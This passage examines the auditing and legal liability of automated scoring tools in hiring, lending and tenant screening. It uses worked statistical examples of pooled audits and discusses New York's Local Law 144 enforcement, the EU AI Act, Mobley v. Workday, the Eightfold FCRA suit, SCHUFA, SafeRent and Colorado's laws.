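In this invented example, two employers share a tool:

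| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Employer Y | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 0.96 |

At Employer X, white applicants do much better, and the difference is too large to be a likely accident ($z$ of about 2.9). In the pooled audit, Black applicants do slightly better. This happens because three-quarters of the Black applicants applied to Employer Y, which selects most people, compared with half of the white applicants:

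$$0.25 \times 30\% + 0.75 \times 80\% = 67.5\%, \qquad 0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 80\% = 65\%.$$

Employer X can post the pooled figures and comply with the law. Pooling hid milder gaps in the pymetrics data.

Pooling data across employers can also produce a false alarm. Suppose Employer X selects 20% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants, and Employer Y selects 80% of each. If 300 Black applicants apply to X and 100 to Y, while 100 white applicants apply to each, the pooled selection rates are 35% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants. The ratio is 0.70, though each employer selects both groups at the same rate.

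An auditor can avoid both mistakes by comparing applicants within each employer before adding up the results. In the first example, if Black applicants had passed at the white rate at each employer, 50 would have passed at X and 240 at Y, or 290 in total. Only 270 did, a shortfall of 20. In the false alarm, there is no shortfall. But even the corrected total gives a ratio of 270/290, or 0.93, which looks harmless. The auditor would have to list the employers separately to show that the whole shortfall is at X.

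There is a reasonable case for allowing some pooling, since a company that hires 15 people a year can't produce meaningful ratios for 23 groups and would otherwise have to use test data. That reason doesn't apply to Employer X, whose own 200 applicants are enough to reveal the problem.

Readers often can't tell when an audit pools data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers had posted audits with many identical figures. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington, for example, seemed to share the same analyses. All the repeated results came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and nearly all concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling would be a lawful explanation, but the researchers couldn't confirm it in every case. The duplicates also show that several employers use the same tool, which applicants would otherwise struggle to find out.

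The vendor and its auditor are best placed to compare Employer X with Employer Y, but neither has to publish each employer's figures or give them to the city. DCWP's guidance says the vendor isn't responsible for the audit, although it may arrange one for its clients.

### Complaints that went to the wrong office

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the city council that it had received few (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

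The lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, and an applicant whose employer never sent a notice has no obvious way of knowing either. Complaints could also go astray. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results that December. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their article appeared on the blog of DCI, which sells audits and so benefits if the city enforces the law.)

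DCWP had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DLA Piper adds that DCWP had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

The review of those 32 companies could not have caught the most basic violation, which is using a covered tool without publishing an audit. DCWP took the companies' names from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits.

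DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts, check that audits are renewed each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to investigate why complaints are so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to pursue all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. *Null Compliance* had said that the law gives the city no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the city can.

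The city's general approach to enforcement has since become tougher. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the change under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Tougher enforcement could extend to hiring tools, but new rules for them don't seem to be a priority. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists planned changes to the rules on horse-drawn cabs, funeral prices and storage fees, but none to the rules on hiring software, so the rules on pooling and the median will probably stay as they are for now. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

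Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a covered tool, and that the agency publish every audit in one place and keep the old ones. This would make audits much easier to find and compare, but an employer that decides its tool isn't covered would still have nothing to register. The city could close that gap by requiring every large employer that scores applicants to file a short declaration, in which those that think they are exempt explain why. It would be much easier to penalise an employer for a false declaration than for saying nothing.

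### Banks that test what they buy

US bank supervisors expect each bank to test the models it buys on its own customers. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 2011, shaped this practice. It described validation as checking that a model's design was sound, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its forecasts with actual outcomes. The supervisors expected a bank that bought a model to ask the vendor for its test results, monitor the model with the bank's own data, and plan for the vendor withdrawing it. They also treated frequent overrides as a sign that a model might need rebuilding.

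Under this approach, a lender in Employer X's position couldn't answer its examiner by citing another lender's good results. Examiners also visit banks without waiting for a borrower to complain. But the guidance mainly addressed models that lose banks money, and a score can forecast defaults well while giving two groups very different approval rates. Other laws forbid discrimination in lending, but outside mortgages, US lenders generally can't ask applicants their race, so a bank that wants to check for discrimination usually has to infer applicants' race.

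Testing bank by bank has a weakness of its own. Suppose a vendor's score predicts that 5% of a certain kind of borrower will default, and the true rate is 6.5%. Twenty small banks each make 200 such loans. Each expects 10 defaults and typically sees 13, which is only about one standard deviation too many, so none of them has much reason to worry. Together they expect 200 and see 260, which is more than four standard deviations too many. (A recession could produce the same excess, so someone would still have to rule that out.)

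Pooling data hides Employer X's disparity, but it can also reveal an error that no single bank has enough loans to notice. Whoever monitors a shared tool therefore needs the combined data and a record of which organization each entry came from. A supervisor that examines several banks using the same score could compare their results, but it would still miss some lenders, because different agencies supervise different banks and many online lenders aren't banks.

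### Monitoring under the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk tools to monitor each tool for as long as it remains in use. They will have to collect and analyse data on how it performs, from deployers and other sources, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. For hiring and credit tools, these duties have been delayed to December 2027.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor the tool as the vendor instructs and pass relevant information to the vendor. If a deployer has reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the vendor and the national authority and stop using the tool. It must also keep the tool's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months. Under Article 73, vendors must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents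 include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination.

Unlike New York's law, this lets someone compare Employer X with Employer Y. The vendor may still not see the disparity, though. If its data end with the recommendation, as pymetrics's did, it depends on employers to report whom they interviewed. European vendors often won't know applicants' ethnicity either, because data protection law restricts collecting it. Vendors may also be reluctant to look hard for disparities, since they might have to explain one to their best customer.

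The duty to report an incident depends on somebody first concluding that one has occurred. A ratio of 0.60 is a reason to investigate, but EU discrimination law has no fixed threshold, so a vendor could decide in good faith that nothing reportable had happened. The logs may not resolve the question, because they record what the software did and not necessarily whether a manager opened the file of someone she rejected. Unless another law requires longer storage, the employer may also have deleted the logs by the time an applicant rejected in January complains in September.

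National authorities can demand documents and logs when they investigate, but vendors don't have to routinely send them results for each deployer. So an authority would need some reason to suspect a particular employer before asking for its records. A vendor's monitoring covers only its own clients.

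## Who is liable, the user of the score or its vendor

An applicant who thinks a scoring tool treated her unfairly can sue without waiting for a regulator, but she has to work out whom to sue. The vendor will say its customers make the decisions. Workday, whose software handles job applications for many large employers, says its customers keep "full control" of hiring, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The employer will say it bought a tool the vendor had tested.

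In the hypothetical pooled audit, the vendor's tool had an impact ratio of 0.96 across two employers but 0.60 at Employer X. The vendor could truthfully say that its tool had passed, and Employer X that it had relied on the result.

US law doesn't excuse Employer X on that ground. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers "disparate impact", in which a practice excludes far more of one group and the employer can't justify it by the needs of the job, even if the employer didn't intend the effect or know about it. But a suit against Employer X covers only its own applicants, so someone whom 100 employers rejected through the same software would need 100 lawsuits, each based on one rejection. Suing the vendor would be much more practical, if the law allows it.

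### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided whether his claims could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

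Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. This applies whether the agent does that job with software or with people reading CVs.

Lin put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyers in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers buy it without knowing about the screening. The lawyers accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew. If the vendor weren't liable either, no one would be, which Lin called "the very gap" that liability for agents exists to fill.

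Most software companies are not agents under this test. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet took no part in the decision. Mobley alleges that Workday's software does take part, because it recommends some candidates and rejects others instead of just applying rules the employer wrote.

Workday pointed to an earlier ruling that employees can't sue individual supervisors as agents. Lin replied that an employer controls its supervisors closely, so holding the employer liable is enough to deter their misconduct. Mobley doesn't allege that Workday's customers control its algorithms in the same way.

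Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, leaving his disparate impact claims.

His evidence at that point was mostly the rejections. One arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests that no person had read the application. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* says that he was rejected within minutes each time, but the court's order describes another rejection that came a month later. Lin compared his record to 100 qualified applicants like him all being rejected by one employer.

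The comparison favors Mobley. If an applicant has a 10% chance of an interview for each job and the outcomes are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is about 1 in 38,000. At 3% per job it is about 5%, and many people applying through a platform this large would have such a streak by bad luck alone. In the pymetrics data, the same people can also fail repeatedly because different models give them similar results, whatever their race or age. (Mobley alleges in his complaint that Workday's tools use pymetrics.) So the streak is a good reason to look at Workday's records, which is all that Lin had to decide, but it is weak evidence of what those records will show.

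### One question about many employers

Under federal age discrimination law, people with similar claims can opt in to a single "collective action". In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed Mobley to notify people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 without getting its recommendation. The standard at this step is low, and Workday can ask Lin to break up the collective after the two sides exchange evidence.

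Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone and that customers can switch off or ignore its AI features, but Lin was not persuaded. One Workday tool compares the skills on a CV with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought a "low" could count as a refusal to recommend, but left the two sides to discuss which ratings should count as recommendations. An applicant belongs to the collective if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result wasn't a recommendation, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

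How much weight each employer gave the score doesn't matter at this stage. Suppose two employers have the same tool, and each interviews 30% of its applicants under 40. Employer A interviews half of the people the tool recommends and nobody else. Employer B ignores the tool.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends, at both employers | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Employer A interviews | 30% | 22.5% | 0.75 |
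| Employer B interviews | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |

Older applicants lost interviews only at Employer A, but those the tool didn't recommend at Employer B could also join the collective if Employer B received their scores. Lin reasons that the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. That injury is enough for applicants who plan to use Workday again and want a court order to stop the practice. Applicants who want money may have to show more, such as that they were qualified, and the court can decide those questions person by person later.

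Lin also accepted that the tool's effects might differ between employers, as long as statistics could show a net effect overall. Pooling employers' results can mislead, as it can in New York's audits, so experts on either side will have to compare older and younger applicants within each employer before combining the results.

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and warned that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people. The definition will exclude many of them, and Lin did not accept that the number of people allegedly harmed was a reason to withhold notice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that in July 2025 she added applicants scored or screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and that in December she approved a plan for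 notifying people. By April 2026 there were thousands of plaintiffs, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

### Where the Workday case stands

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far have decided only which claims may continue and who may join them.

In March 2026 Judge Lin ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law, HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so an appeal could still end the whole age discrimination collective action. Workday asked for permission to appeal on this point before trial, but the court refused because an appeal wouldn't bring the case closer to ending while the two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring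 Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (7 July 2026).

On 22 June 2026 Lin let most of the newest claims go on. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, summarise the ruling:

| Claim or theory | Result in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Discrimination by sex, race and age under California law | Continues |
| Rejection of one plaintiff through signs of illness, such as medical leave | Continues |
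| Discrimination against an Asian American plaintiff | Dismissed, because she hadn't asked permission to add it |
| Workday's liability as an employer that uses the same methods to hire its own staff | Struck out, for the same reason |

Mobley's earlier federal claims about race, age and disability weren't at issue in that ruling.

The California claims may matter most to other vendors. Lin held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination, so the plaintiffs needn't first win a case against each employer. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Over Workday's objection that this made no sense for a Texan applying to a Texas employer for a job in Texas, Lin also held that the law can cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California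 headquarters.

Workday calls the claims false. It says its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). If the case reaches trial, the plaintiffs will have to show a real disparity and trace it to Workday's software. Workday could reply that the software merely did what each employer wanted, which would make it more like the spreadsheet. It could also answer the age claim by arguing that the tool relied on a reasonable factor other than age, a defense that is easier to establish than business necessity under Title VII.

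### Scores as consumer reports

A second lawsuit relies on consumer-reporting law instead of alleging bias. On 20 January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. They say these scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the 1970 federal law that governs credit bureaus and background checks. They also rely on a similar California law.

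If they are right, applicants would gain the rights listed in National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026) before an employer acts on a score. The employer would have to tell applicants about the report and get their authorisation, and certify to the vendor that it was following the rules. Applicants could see the information about them, dispute it and have errors corrected.

These rights would help most when the data are wrong. An applicant whose profile leaves out her last job could have it added before the employer rejects her. The rights would help much less if the profile is accurate but the model scores it badly. The FCRA doesn't give people a right to a sensible score or to have a person review it.

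The FCRA also sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, without proof of loss. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 500,000 applicants, Eightfold would owe between $50 million and $500 million. The size of any award would depend on how many people's reports Eightfold unlawfully supplied to employers, so the billion profiles in its database, which Mondaq highlights, are a poor guide to it.

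Whether the vendor is liable depends largely on where its data came from. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold collects information from social media and other outside sources. Jacobs's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* reports that Eightfold denies this and told Reuters it uses only what candidates provide or employers share. A vendor that gathers facts about people and sells employers an assessment closely resembles a background-check company, while one that only processes an employer's own files is more like a supplier of database software.

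TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* puts Eightfold closer to the second kind and argues that legislators should settle the matter. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) suggests two likely defences. Eightfold could claim an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with the person, or argue that it doesn't assemble information to supply reports to others. The second defence seems hard to reconcile with a product that produces scores for employers to read, though the court may disagree.

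The plaintiffs have lost one source of support. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that hiring scores were probably consumer reports, but it withdrew the guidance under the Trump administration. The main question in the case is undecided, and the allegations are unproven.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

The EU's highest court addressed a similar gap in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and said the bank had made the decision.

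The GDPR's rights to information about automated decisions apply to whoever makes the decision, and a bank generally can't explain a score that another company calculated. If only the bank had counted as making the decision, the applicant would have been left without an explanation. The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Lin reasoned similarly in the Workday case, though she was interpreting a different kind of law. Both courts found that if the vendor weren't responsible, the person affected would have no remedy against anyone.

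Under the European test, the vendor's duties depend on what its customers do. Suppose two banks buy the same score from a credit bureau. One refuses 98% of applicants below its cut-off, while the other reads their files and refuses 60%. The score probably counts as a decision when the first bank buys it, but perhaps not when the second does. The bureau may not know either bank's refusal rate, and the applicant almost certainly doesn't.

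Even the 98% isn't conclusive. People with low scores often also have low incomes and large debts, so a bank that never saw the score might refuse most of them anyway. Applicants with low scores but otherwise strong files would provide better evidence. If the bank approves many of them, it isn't drawing strongly on the score.

German courts have since disagreed about whether banks rely on SCHUFA's scores in this way. Some have awarded damages, while others have dismissed claims because the claimant couldn't show that a particular lender's decision had depended on the score. Austria's data protection authority took up the question itself and issued an order against the credit bureau KSV1870 in 2025. A regulator can establish this kind of reliance more easily than a rejected borrower, who usually has only a letter, because it can demand the lender's records.

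### The SafeRent settlement

Landlords and their screening companies divide responsibility in the same way. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had good references and a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have paid much of her rent, when she applied for a flat. The management company turned her down because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. When she objected, the management company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

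Louis and others sued SafeRent for disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. They argued that the score was based on credit history and old debts but not on the voucher, which made those debts a poor predictor of whether the landlord would get paid. SafeRent said that landlords made the decisions. In 2023 the judge let the main housing discrimination claims against SafeRent continue.

SafeRent settled without admitting fault, and the court approved the terms in November 2024. The company agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, not to give landlords a score or a recommendation to accept or decline for applicants with vouchers unless an independent body had validated the score for those applicants. Landlords can still see the underlying records.

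A settlement doesn't bind other courts, so the case leaves the vendor's legal position open. Its terms are unusual because most rules in this field are meant to make someone consider more than the score, whereas this agreement removes the score for a group of people for whom it may not work. The landlord then has to read the file or use some other rule of thumb, which could be better or worse than the score.

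### Colorado's two laws

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on automated decisions in work, credit, housing and other important fields. The act would have required both vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision. Many deployers would also have had to assess their systems' effects in writing. Legislators postponed the act, then repealed it before it took effect.

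The governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on the person affected, with provisions on notice, explanation, data correction and human review. Human review on request will have the same limits as it does in the UK.

The new law also bars contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to someone else. This addresses what Mondaq calls a "liability squeeze" on employers, in which courts are holding vendors more accountable while vendors write contracts that pass the cost back to their customers.

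Such contracts weaken the vendor's reason to fix its tool. Suppose a flaw costs each of 100 employers $10,000 in expected claims, or $1 million in total, and the vendor could repair it for $200,000. A vendor that pays the claims will make the repair. If the contract makes each employer pay its own share, the vendor saves nothing by repairing the tool, and no single employer would spend $200,000 to save $10,000. The employers could split the cost, but first they would have to discover that they share the problem, and they won't learn that from their own records.

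### Federal agencies withdraw

The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley when Workday tried to have his case dismissed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency later deleted the guidance it had cited. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

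The order directs agencies but can't repeal Title VII. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and could still do so if the EEOC withdraws its guidelines as planned. Lin approved the age collective three weeks after the order. AARP, a large organisation for older Americans, has since filed in support of the disparate impact theory, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

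The loss to applicants so far is smaller than it sounds, because the agency had done little. Even before the order, the EEOC had not brought a suit of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). (It had sued a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants, but that software applied a fixed age limit, much like Lin's spreadsheet.)

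The retreat from federal enforcement probably matters more in the longer run. The EEOC can investigate an employer without knowing in advance what it will find, and can demand data that an applicant doesn't have, whereas a private plaintiff has to suspect the tool first. Claims Journal reports that few suits have been brought over these tools, partly, experts say, because applicants don't know when employers use them. With less federal enforcement, more will depend on the rare applicant who notices a pattern and finds a lawyer willing to spend years on the case. The retreat also makes claims like the one against Eightfold more attractive, since they don't depend on disparate impact.

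### What each rule rewards

These rules differ in how much a human reviewer can change, and therefore in what they encourage vendors and deployers to do.

| Rule | Liability depends on | Effect of a reviewer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| *SCHUFA* test | Whether the lender draws strongly on the score | None in law, but may hide the reliance |
| Vendor as agent | Whether the vendor's tool takes part in selecting people | Little, if the tool still recommends |
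| FCRA, if it covers hiring scores | Whether the employer used the score at all | None |
| Disparate impact | Whether a selection practice excludes one group without good reason | None, because the same people advance |

A rule that turns on heavy reliance rewards real review, but it also rewards appointing a nominal reviewer, and a rough calculation shows how strong that temptation can be. Suppose an employer's software recommends rejecting 10,000 applicants, and the employer expects to save $50,000 in legal risk if it can say that a person decided. At $25 an hour and two minutes per file, real review costs about $8,300. Clicking "reject" every five seconds costs about $350. The pretence is cheaper unless the chance of exposure is at least

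$$\frac{8{,}333-347}{50{,}000} \approx 16\%.$$

Few employers face a 16% chance that somebody will examine their logs. A regulator could change employers' incentives by inspecting more often, by fining them more for pretending to review decisions than for openly automating them, or by making them prove that review took place.

The FCRA avoids this problem. Its duties apply before an employer rejects someone based "in whole or in part" on a consumer report, so an employer gains nothing by claiming that the score was only one factor. The drawback is that an employer that reads every file carefully would have the same burden as one that reads none.

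Better results can help an employer defend against a disparate impact claim, but overrides at the end of the process aren't always enough. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that Black candidates failed much more often, and then promoted enough of those who passed to make the final figures look fair. The US Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because the people who had failed the test never got the chance to be promoted. By the same logic, a recruiter who balances her shortlist does nothing for the applicants the software has already removed. The employer would have to correct the screening step.

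Vendor liability has the same effect, with one exception. A vendor isn't an agent when its software only applies criteria the employer chose, so it has a reason to offer tools with many settings and let customers pick the weights. The employer would then have more nominal control and more of the liability.
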